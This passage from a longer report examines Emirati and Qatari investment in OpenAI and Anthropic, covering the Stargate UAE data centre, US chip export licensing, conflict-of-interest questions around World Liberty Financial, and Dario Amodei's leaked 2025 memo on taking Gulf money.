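Emirati money mattered much more in the following round. In September OpenAI set out to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, OpenAI presented its price as fixed and had no lead investor, whereas investors normally propose terms and one of them leads the negotiation over price. MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might together contribute up to $10 billion, the clearest figure reported for Emirati money in any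 OpenAI round.

Some investors thought the valuation was too high, and by 22 October OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, still almost 50% higher than in March. UAE investors and the American investment firm Coatue were now leading the round, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*.

The round also shrank. Investors sent $11 billion on 6 November, and Deutscher reports that up to $9 billion more might follow. The total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which cites CNBC. *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, from the Chinese business site TMTPost, relays a report that the UAE group, including MGX, would be the largest investor and had promised billions, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing a few hundred million.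 If this second-hand report is right, Coatue was considering only a small share of the round despite being a co-leader.

If the UAE group did invest the full $10 billion in a $20 billion round that autumn, it would have supplied half the money in return for about 0.8 per cent of the company. That $10 billion would cover only 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's chip and data centre commitments, but without it OpenAI would probably have had to accept a smaller round or a lower valuation.

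OpenAI played down its need for capital, pitching the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, which it expects in 2027. With annualised revenue of about $50 billion, it was not about to run out of money. But it had told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and few private investors can contribute billions at a time. Altman said in September that it would be "ill-advised" to go public then, and Stanciuc reports that the company cited its focus on AI safety as a reason for the delay. If so, delaying the listing partly for safety left OpenAI more dependent on state funds for another year.

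OpenAI was also negotiating for additional computing capacity in the UAE, according to one of CNBC's sources, as Dina reports. On 2 November, four days before the first money arrived, Altman was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Under one, Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. Another is a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to supply OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. No published report says that the investment depended on these agreements. But Abu Dhabi's state companies were by now OpenAI's shareholders, suppliers and customers at once, and a dispute over one of these relationships could put the others at risk.

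### Altman's reasons

In public, Altman has mostly explained why the UAE is a good partner and has seldom defended taking Gulf money itself. In June 2023 he said the country had been talking about AI "since before it was cool". In February 2024, a few days after the reports about the chip venture, he said it could become a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, according to a Fortune headline. Such a sandbox lets companies try a new technology under supervision before the government settles the rules. At the November signing he praised Abu Dhabi and the UAE for setting a "bold, global standard" in using AI and making sure everyone benefits from it.

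These reasons have some merit. The Emirati government took AI seriously early on, and it can move fast. But it can move fast partly because it has no opposition parties to persuade, and Altman's 2024 article had warned about what governments of that kind might do with AI.

OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for partner governments, comes closer to resolving this. In its statement of principles, OpenAI says it wants a broad international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". OpenAI seems to consider AI democratic because of who builds it and the values behind it, regardless of which government buys it. On that reading, an absolute monarchy can join the coalition as a customer or a host. The position is coherent and has a practical argument for it, since a Gulf state that can't get American AI may buy Chinese AI. But it gives up the stronger claim that what matters is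 keeping AI out of authoritarian hands. It also concerns the use of AI, so it does little to justify selling the state a share of the company.

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's interest in Gulf capital is that few potential funders have enough money. A technology executive told The New Yorker that only a handful of entities can choose to spend $100 billion a year: the American government, the four or five biggest American technology companies, the Saudis and the Emiratis. OpenAI competes with several of those companies, which makes the Gulf states attractive even to someone who does not particularly like them.

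Some former colleagues think the drawbacks of Gulf capital outweigh its benefits. One former OpenAI executive called the decision to extend Stargate to Abu Dhabi "the most reckless thing that has been done", because he objected to placing powerful AI in the Gulf. The other staff objections reported in The New Yorker concern infrastructure, Saudi Arabia or bidding between governments, and none is specifically about MGX's shares in OpenAI.

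### Whose money OpenAI would refuse

OpenAI appears never to have published a limit on whose money it would take. The principles of OpenAI for Countries are to maintain the company's technological lead, build the coalition and keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. None of them covers who may own shares. In his 2024 article, Altman treated foreign investment as a matter for Washington to regulate, which leaves the company free to accept whatever the law allows. The consultant's account suggests that he already thought this way in 2018.

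OpenAI may have private limits on whose money it takes. It could have turned away Chinese or Russian investors without saying so, and American law would rule out many of them anyway. The closest it has come to a refusal on record is ending the countries plan, but that decision dropped a fundraising method and set no rule about investors. Anthropic reportedly turned down a lawful Saudi buyer in 2024, also without publishing a rule. No comparable refusal by OpenAI is known.

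### When staff objected

Staff pressure probably stopped the countries plan. Hedley's explanation fits the timing, and OpenAI was then a small nonprofit whose programmers had taken large pay cuts to work there. If a few of the best had left, there would have been little for governments to bid on. Clark's protest over Neom is a weaker example of staff pressure working, because Altman left the board only as evidence against the crown prince accumulated, and he might have left anyway.

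The chip venture shows how much less influence OpenAI's staff had by 2024. Most heard of it too late to object before Altman took it to investors. Leike's message asked for an accurate description of the safety teams' role but did not ask Altman to stop. The Commerce Department, rather than staff, rejected chip factories in the UAE. Leike resigned that year, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

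Employees still had great power when they acted together. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, most of them threatened to leave with him, and he was back in less than five days. Money was surely one of their motives, among others. The investment firm Thrive had been about to make a deal that would let employees sell millions of dollars in shares, and it indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. When staff sold shares again in October 2025, Abu Dhabi's MGX was among the buyers. In 2017 a threat to resign could end a plan to raise money from rival governments, but an employee who objected to Abu Dhabi's money now could be objecting to the buyer of their own shares.

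## OpenAI's data centre project in Abu Dhabi, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 OpenAI joined G42 and four other companies in a plan to build Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi. The cluster will draw one gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Unlike MGX's purchase of OpenAI shares, the project will bring technology to Abu Dhabi. Altman had wanted to build in the Gulf since 2023, but the Biden administration had held him back, and it was the Trump administration that helped him.

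### What the partners are building

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a UAE-US AI Campus, with 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department said the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run data centres on the largest scale. At full capacity the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

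A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. The full cluster would be a fifth of the planned campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Khazna, a data centre developer that G42 controls, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, Cisco supplies networking and security equipment, and SoftBank is backing the project, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

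Ownership of the cluster is less clear. Phenomenal World calls it a joint venture, while OpenAI calls the other companies partners. G42 provides the site and the buildings, but the announcements don't specify who owns the chips inside. In a dispute between the partners, OpenAI would have a weaker claim to the chips if it rented them than if it owned them.

Reports also disagree about what the reported $30 billion cost covers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives that figure for the one-gigawatt cluster, while Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026) gives it for the whole campus. Reuters is probably right, because AI data centres have recently cost tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt.

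In exchange, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres, including OpenAI's own. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes this as a commitment to make "matching investments". Taken literally, this would require another $30 billion of investment in the United States for a $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi. Some of that money may not be new, since MGX had agreed to fund Stargate in America four months earlier.

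The project's size is consistent with OpenAI's stated principle of keeping its most advanced infrastructure in America. The Abu Dhabi cluster would cost about 6 per cent of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners plan to spend on Stargate in the United States.

### Microsoft's deal with G42

Microsoft had worked out terms for this kind of partnership a year before OpenAI. Phenomenal World recounts that the Commerce Department under Biden negotiated secretly with G42's leaders and persuaded them to give up Chinese technology. Fortune (2023) reported that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in December 2023 the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times that month. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

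G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and received limited access to American chips in return. The licences for Microsoft's facility in the UAE came with conditions on cybersecurity and national security. Microsoft says that meeting those conditions allowed it to bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips into the country.

G42 has since built a standing system around such conditions, called the Regulated Technology Environment. This is a set of security and compliance controls for advanced chips, which G42 says has approval under Commerce Department guidelines (company statement carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). In February 2026 G42 also built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

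The Microsoft deal shows that G42 will accept demanding conditions when it wants chips badly enough, but it is weaker evidence of how G42 would behave once it had them. Microsoft began with a modest number of chips in a facility it ran itself, and it owned part of G42 and had a seat on its board. According to CSIS, G42 told scholars who visited in late 2024 that it wanted 10 to 100 times as much data centre capacity as the Microsoft agreement provided. American officials can check one building fairly easily, but a 5-gigawatt campus is much harder. G42 would still have a reason to comply, because chips go out of date within a few years and it will need American permission for the next ones too.

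### The chip agreement and the licences

Biden's chip framework was repealed two days before Trump unveiled the campus, but exporting Nvidia's best chips to the UAE still required a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department required licences for countries on certain lists, and that the UAE was on one because of concerns about missile technology.

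The May 2025 agreement allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20 per cent going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Phenomenal World assigns the entire allowance to G42, which doesn't fit the other reports. A 20 per cent share would give G42, which Washington had recently distrusted, up to 100,000 chips a year.

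The licences themselves came slowly, and American companies got them first.

| Date | Who could receive chips | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| Autumn 2025 | American operators of data centres in the UAE | Chips worth tens of billions of dollars |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
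| July 2026 | The UAE government, eight American companies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed and no number in the rule |

The autumn licences were the first that Nvidia received under the May agreement, and they covered no chips for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which relays Bloomberg. G42's approval in November depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approval covered about a third of G42's reported yearly share. The numbers in the table can't be meaningfully added together, because a GB300 is two generations newer than an A100 and far more powerful. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the two governments signed it.

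In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring individual licences for a list of approved recipients. The list includes OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Companies that are not on the list can apply and should get an answer within about a month. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. The bureau also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

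The bureau expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year as a result. Each of those applications would have given officials a chance to refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it. Controls on dangerous uses and users still apply, and every user of the chips, not just the buyer, must be on the approved list. But the list now includes all Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had said that the campus's computing power was for American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies. The new rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy the same chips but doesn't give them space on the campus.

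The rule may also make it easier for Emirati companies to buy stakes in American ones. Companies on the list will have to make fewer filings with the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that by September 2026 G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Xiao gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. A sale would give American companies control of OpenAI's landlord and make G42's links to China matter less, but the data centre would remain in the United Arab Emirates.

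### OpenAI's case for the project

OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the start of a "democratically powered AI network". It was the first of ten partnerships the company wanted to form with governments, which it described as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI said the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population, and that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. It also stressed that it had worked closely with the US government, and it thanked Trump for making the deal possible.

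The argument about China is stronger than the one about democracy. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. If the United States had refused, Abu Dhabi could have kept Huawei as a supplier and offered Chinese models to its neighbours. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) likewise describes the chip approvals as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and lists the precedent they set as a benefit to the United States.

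It is harder to say what makes the project democratic. OpenAI's announcement includes no condition on surveillance, censorship or political prisoners. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. Some of those agencies watch the country's dissidents. OpenAI could reply that the agencies don't need a data centre in Abu Dhabi for this, since they could reach its models on servers elsewhere or use free ones. That is largely true, but the objection then applies to OpenAI's sales to the Emirati government. If OpenAI meant to spread democratic values, it could make them a condition of service wherever the servers were.

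### Could China get access?

The office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, a House Democrat, published a letter expressing "significant concerns" about whether companies such as G42 have adequate safeguards against diversion to China. One doubt is whether G42 fully broke with China, since it reportedly only moved its Chinese shares to Lunate. A G42 representative also admitted to visiting scholars that much of the Chinese hardware it scrapped had already lost much of its value. The scholars found it odd that Beijing never complained, since it has punished other countries for removing Chinese equipment, and wondered whether there was a quiet understanding.

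*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argued that the July 2026 rule would strengthen AI security. The two governments have promised stricter checks on who uses the computing power, and the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE. G42 also has reason to prevent leaks, because a proven one could end its access to American chips.

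A Chinese company could more plausibly rent computing power from Stargate UAE remotely, through a front company, than smuggle chips out of it, because OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster and would notice if racks of GB300s went missing. Checks on customers therefore matter more than physical security. American companies will do those checks at Stargate UAE, but G42 does them in the data centres it runs for its own customers, which the July rule lets it fill with chips without a licence.

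### Training models or only running them

The partners mostly describe the site as a place to run models, not to train them. G42 says the campus will provide compute capacity and "low-latency inferencing" for the region, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Low-latency inferencing means using a finished model to answer requests with little delay. The location suits this because nearby users get faster replies. Training doesn't need to be near users, though it would benefit from cheap power and quick construction.

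No published term of the deal forbids OpenAI from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI calls Stargate its plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training. The July 2026 rule approves recipients and chip types without distinguishing training from inference. The detailed conditions of the earlier licences are not public and could include a limit on training.

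The data centre's hardware would be capable of training AI models. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips. In late 2024, xAI reportedly raised $6 billion to buy 100,000 older H100 chips for Colossus, the supercomputer on which it trains its models. The full gigawatt would be five times as large as the first phase.

Training is also hard to separate from inference in practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program grades the attempts, so much of the computing work is inference, or running the model. OpenAI could do that part in Abu Dhabi and update the model in the United States. In a memo that July, Amodei opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, but anyone writing a rule against training there would need to decide whether such work counts as training.

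### Theft, seizure and pressure

The models could be stolen even if training were banned, because running a model also puts its weights in the data centre. OpenAI would not be the only company taking this risk, as Microsoft says it uses its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

The UAE government has better opportunities to spy on the Abu Dhabi cluster than a distant spy agency has to spy on a data centre in the United States, though American data centres are not proof against foreign spies either. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, but Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both the country's security and the company that owns the buildings, and his government decides who may enter the country to work there. OpenAI could reduce the danger by keeping its newest models out of Abu Dhabi until they were no longer at the frontier, but it has not publicly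 committed to doing so.

If the UAE seized the data centre, as the Biden officials had feared a Gulf ruler might, it would lose Nvidia's spare parts and future chips, drive away its other American partners, and anger the United States, which helps defend it from Iran. Seizure would make sense only if the ruler believed that the models he could train in the next few months were worth more than all of that. Few people would expect it today, but someone who thinks AI will soon decide the balance of power between states, as Tahnoon reportedly does, might judge the trade-off differently.

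Quieter pressure is more likely. The government could ask for the records of a ChatGPT user it suspects, or ask that the service avoid certain subjects, and it could slow down permits or visas if OpenAI refused. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it would handle such requests. It would be in a reasonable position to resist, since the whole cluster would cost less than 5 per cent of the $665 billion it has committed to chips and data centres, and losing the cluster would hurt the company without threatening it. But a refusal could also strain its relationship with Abu Dhabi, which is an investor and customer.

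### World Liberty Financial

OpenAI defends the project largely by citing the American government's approval. The president's family, meanwhile, was doing business with some of the Emiratis involved in it. Trump's sons Donald Jr. and Eric co-founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, Emirati officials and companies bought nearly half of the company for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration, with Tahnoon's backing.

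*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX then bought a $2 billion stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. A stablecoin's issuer promises to exchange each digital token for a dollar, and can keep the interest on the dollars it holds in the meantime. At 4 per cent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as people held the tokens. Phenomenal World describes the $2 billion as an investment in World Liberty, which overstates what the Trump family's company received.

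Two weeks after that transaction, the White House agreed to let the UAE have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, many of them for G42, according to New York Times reporting quoted by the watchdog group Accountable.US. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said Trump personally gained $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). In a letter to the commerce secretary that August, she added that the Emirati investors had taken board seats at World Liberty and that Commerce Department staff had reportedly warned against giving them the technology (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

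None of this proves that anyone traded chips for cryptocurrency deals. Warren and her colleagues are Trump's political opponents, and the administration has given other reasons: the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its investments in American infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day in November 2025, which suggests a policy towards the Gulf in general rather than a favour to one sheikh. The July 2026 rule is harder to explain that way because it covers only the UAE and promises favourable treatment to MGX by name, even though MGX is an investment company that had just done business with the president's family.

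There is no public evidence that OpenAI had any part in the World Liberty deals. The deals still weaken OpenAI's defence of the project, because Altman's policy of leaving such decisions to Washington makes sense only if officials there decide in the national interest. When the president's family profits from one of the parties, government approval is weaker evidence that the project is safe.

### The war and the state of the project

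The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

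Until then, the debate about Stargate UAE had concentrated on theft and leaks to China, and few people had discussed the risk that a third country would attack it. The war also strengthened the UAE's case in Washington, since the Commerce Department cited Emirati help against Iran as a reason for lifting the licence requirement for chips in July.

Altman was due in Abu Dhabi on the weekend of 13 June to meet executives from G42, MGX, Mubadala and the state oil company ADNOC, but he cancelled the trip. Semafor, which first reported the cancellation, could not establish why. The war had made the region tense, and news had emerged that week that OpenAI had filed initial papers for a stock market listing. Altman was in Abu Dhabi in November to sign new agreements, and OpenAI was by then asking for more computing capacity in the country, so the cancellation was not a sign that relations had cooled.

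OpenAI's plans for a listing give it a reason to watch its ties to G42. The chipmaker Cerebras had to delay its listing because American regulators saw its links to G42 as a possible security problem, and it went public in May 2026.

By September the UAE was redesigning the campus. Six people told Reuters that officials had begun revising the plans soon after the attacks started, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Spreading out the data centres would make the network harder to destroy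 but would leave the operators with more buildings to guard against thieves.

The redesign mostly affects the other 4 gigawatts. The first phase should stay where it is, with added protection from air attack. Builders kept working there through the war, and the companies took measures to protect them at its height, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية.

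The schedule has slipped slightly. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, said that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), in late October, and a company's press release of 17 November in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the opening as expected in 2026. By then, eighteen months after OpenAI announced the cluster, the chips did not require licences and the first shipments had arrived, but the partners had not announced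 that any part of the cluster was running.

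## Anthropic's July 2025 memo on Gulf money

On 20 July 2025, two months after OpenAI announced its cluster in Abu Dhabi, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that their company would also seek money from the Gulf, specifically from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Wired obtained the message, and other outlets have quoted large parts of it. Amodei explained the decision to his staff before Anthropic had announced any deal, whereas most OpenAI employees had learned of Altman's chip venture from a newspaper.

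### What Amodei told staff

Amodei argued that Anthropic should seek Gulf investment to stay competitive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators", writing, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." But he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

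Amodei set two limits. Anthropic would seek only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", as The American Bazaar quotes him, to keep control of its own decisions, and it would not build data centres in the region. He argued that AI would probably be the most powerful technology in the world, and that authoritarian governments could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic* that he called it "dangerous" to hand such governments key AI hardware.

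Amodei was much less worried about selling Claude in the Gulf. He called it a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. The benefits he listed included better health and economic development.

Amodei thought Anthropic would have to defend the limits, because investors who might join later rounds would have some soft power over the company. He worried that it might not get the largest sums without "agreeing to some of these other things", so he proposed to find out how much it could raise without such concessions "and then hold firm if they ask".

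Amodei also presented the decision as second best, because nobody had stopped a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East" (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He wrote that rivals typically thought "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine", which put Anthropic at a significant disadvantage (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). Outsourcing such training runs would go further than OpenAI's announced plan for Abu Dhabi, a 1-gigawatt cluster that its partners mostly describe as a place to run models.

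Amodei expected a "comms headache" if the plan came out. He wrote that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy" and too stupid to understand the substance.

Anthropic has said little publicly about why it took Gulf money. In September 2025 it named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). When The Intercept asked about Abu Dhabi's stake in June 2026, the company declined to comment. The leaked message is therefore still the best evidence of its reasons. In it, Amodei was franker about the harms than he would have been in a press release, but he was also trying to persuade employees, many of whom had presumably joined because of the company's reputation for caution.

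### What Anthropic had asked of Washington

Anthropic had been lobbying for several months when Amodei wrote that the race had not been stopped "at the collective level". In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to require an agreement between governments before a country could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to match American export controls, act against smuggling to China, and ban their companies from working with the Chinese military.

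Stargate UAE would have exceeded that threshold in its first phase, which could power about 100,000 chips. It might also have met the main condition, since the American and Emirati governments reached an agreement that May. Anthropic was asking the American government to set terms for such data centres rather than ban them, so the limit Amodei later described to staff was stricter than the one Anthropic wanted for everyone.

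Anthropic gave more detail the following month in its comments on the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, summarised in its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). The framework had three tiers, and it put the Gulf states and most other countries in the middle one, between close allies, which faced few restrictions, and adversaries, which faced strict ones. A buyer in the middle tier could obtain the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted this threshold lowered because smugglers could place many orders just below it, and it wanted more money for enforcement. But it suggested that middle-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips if their governments reached agreements with Washington.

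The same document contains an early version of Amodei's distinction between money and data centres. Anthropic approved of the framework's caps on computing power abroad partly because they would push countries that wanted the best chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. So three months before the memo, the company already favoured bringing foreign money to the United States while keeping the most powerful clusters there. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented the distinction to excuse a deal. However, Anthropic's comments did not discuss foreign states buying stakes in AI labs, which is different from paying for data centres in the United States.

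The administration instead rescinded the framework three days before it was due to take effect (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #55*, 2025), and then made its chip deal with the Gulf states. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Ben Buchanan, an adviser to Anthropic who had helped design the framework as a Biden official, opposed that deal. This claim comes from one anonymous source and concerns an adviser, so it is weaker evidence of the company's position than its written submissions.

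Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was more measured when he spoke publicly about the deal that month. He saw a case for building data centres with American chips in many countries. But he said that if AI became as powerful as the heads of the labs expected, those data centres would be like factories that could produce "both cars and tanks". He added that the United States would have to examine security especially closely in countries that had not been close to it before.

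These worries were common in Washington. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that some people there feared China would get American chips through the Gulf, and that American companies would increasingly build AI data centres in the region. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in tighter limits. It did not plan to build in the Gulf, so they would have held back OpenAI more. But its lobbying angered White House officials. Altman, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were with Trump on his tour of the Gulf in May, and Anthropic was not represented.

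### Testing the argument

Amodei did not set out a formal argument, but his message and his public statements support this reconstruction:

1. The world is better off if Anthropic stays at the frontier.
2. Anthropic will find it much harder to stay there without Gulf capital.
3. Authoritarian states become dangerous mainly by controlling compute and models, and shares give them control of neither.
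4. Anthropic can accept the money on purely financial terms and refuse any later demands.
5. If Anthropic turns the money down, its rivals will still take it, so refusing would not stop the race.
6. The remaining harms, including richer dictators and bad publicity, are smaller than the benefit.

It follows that Anthropic should take the money but build no data centres in the Gulf.

**Staying at the frontier.** Amodei explained why he wants Anthropic at the frontier in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, released ten days after the memo and transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and others copy it. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments that tie a lab's safety measures to how dangerous its models have become. Anthropic published the first one, and according to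 Amodei, people at other labs who wanted something similar could then point to it when arguing with their own leaders. He said being a strong commercial competitor helps.

Other labs did publish similar policies, so Anthropic can influence what its rivals do. But a well-funded Anthropic also gives those rivals another reason to hurry. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger could accept the point about scaling policies and still prefer a smaller Anthropic. That person would reject the argument for Gulf money because they object to the added funding, whoever the investor is.

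Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion by July 2025, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and was on course to lose about $3 billion that year, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). It was in talks to raise up to $5 billion more. The profile judged that the company was running out of investors who could invest larger sums.

An example Amodei gave in the interview helps explain why a fast-growing company would still need so much money. Suppose a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The model is profitable, but the lab also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so the company loses $800 million that year. If costs and revenue both grow tenfold, it loses $8 billion in 2025. Amodei's example ended there, and he stressed that the figures were not Anthropic's. Another year of growth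 at the same rate would produce a loss of $80 billion. Very few private investors could cover that, and it is not far below the $100 billion he saw in the Gulf.

Amodei sounded more confident in public than he had with his staff. When Kantrowitz asked whether a company with $20 billion could compete with one that had $100 billion, Amodei said it basically could, because Anthropic had a higher density of talent. He also expected its data centres to be roughly as large as its rivals'. The two accounts are compatible, since an efficient company still needs money to grow. But he had reason to stress Anthropic's need for capital when justifying Gulf money to employees, and its strength when customers and investors were listening.

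Anthropic raised $95 billion in two rounds in the first half of 2026. MGX took part in both, but The Intercept judges its stake relatively small. In hindsight, Anthropic could probably have stayed at the frontier on other investors' money. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company's latest round had raised $3.5 billion. He had claimed only that staying at the frontier without Gulf money would be substantially harder. His $100 billion figure was an estimate of all the capital in the region, and no fund had offered Anthropic close to that amount.

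Amodei's distinction between money and compute is sound within limits, since a shareholder without technical access cannot train a model on Anthropic's chips or copy Claude's weights.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim thinks the distinction misses the larger connection. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer after Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Hashim points out that Amodei fears "non-democratic countries with large datacenters" while letting those same countries grow richer by investing in his company. That wealth can buy data centres, and MGX's paper gain on Anthropic, about $20 billion by November 2026, would cover two-thirds of the reported cost of Stargate UAE.

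Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money, however. It hadn't built huge clusters because it needed American permission to import the chips. As long as Washington restricts chip exports, additional investment returns add little to Abu Dhabi's computing power. Hashim's objection becomes stronger as the restrictions weaken, and they were already weakening when Amodei wrote the memo.

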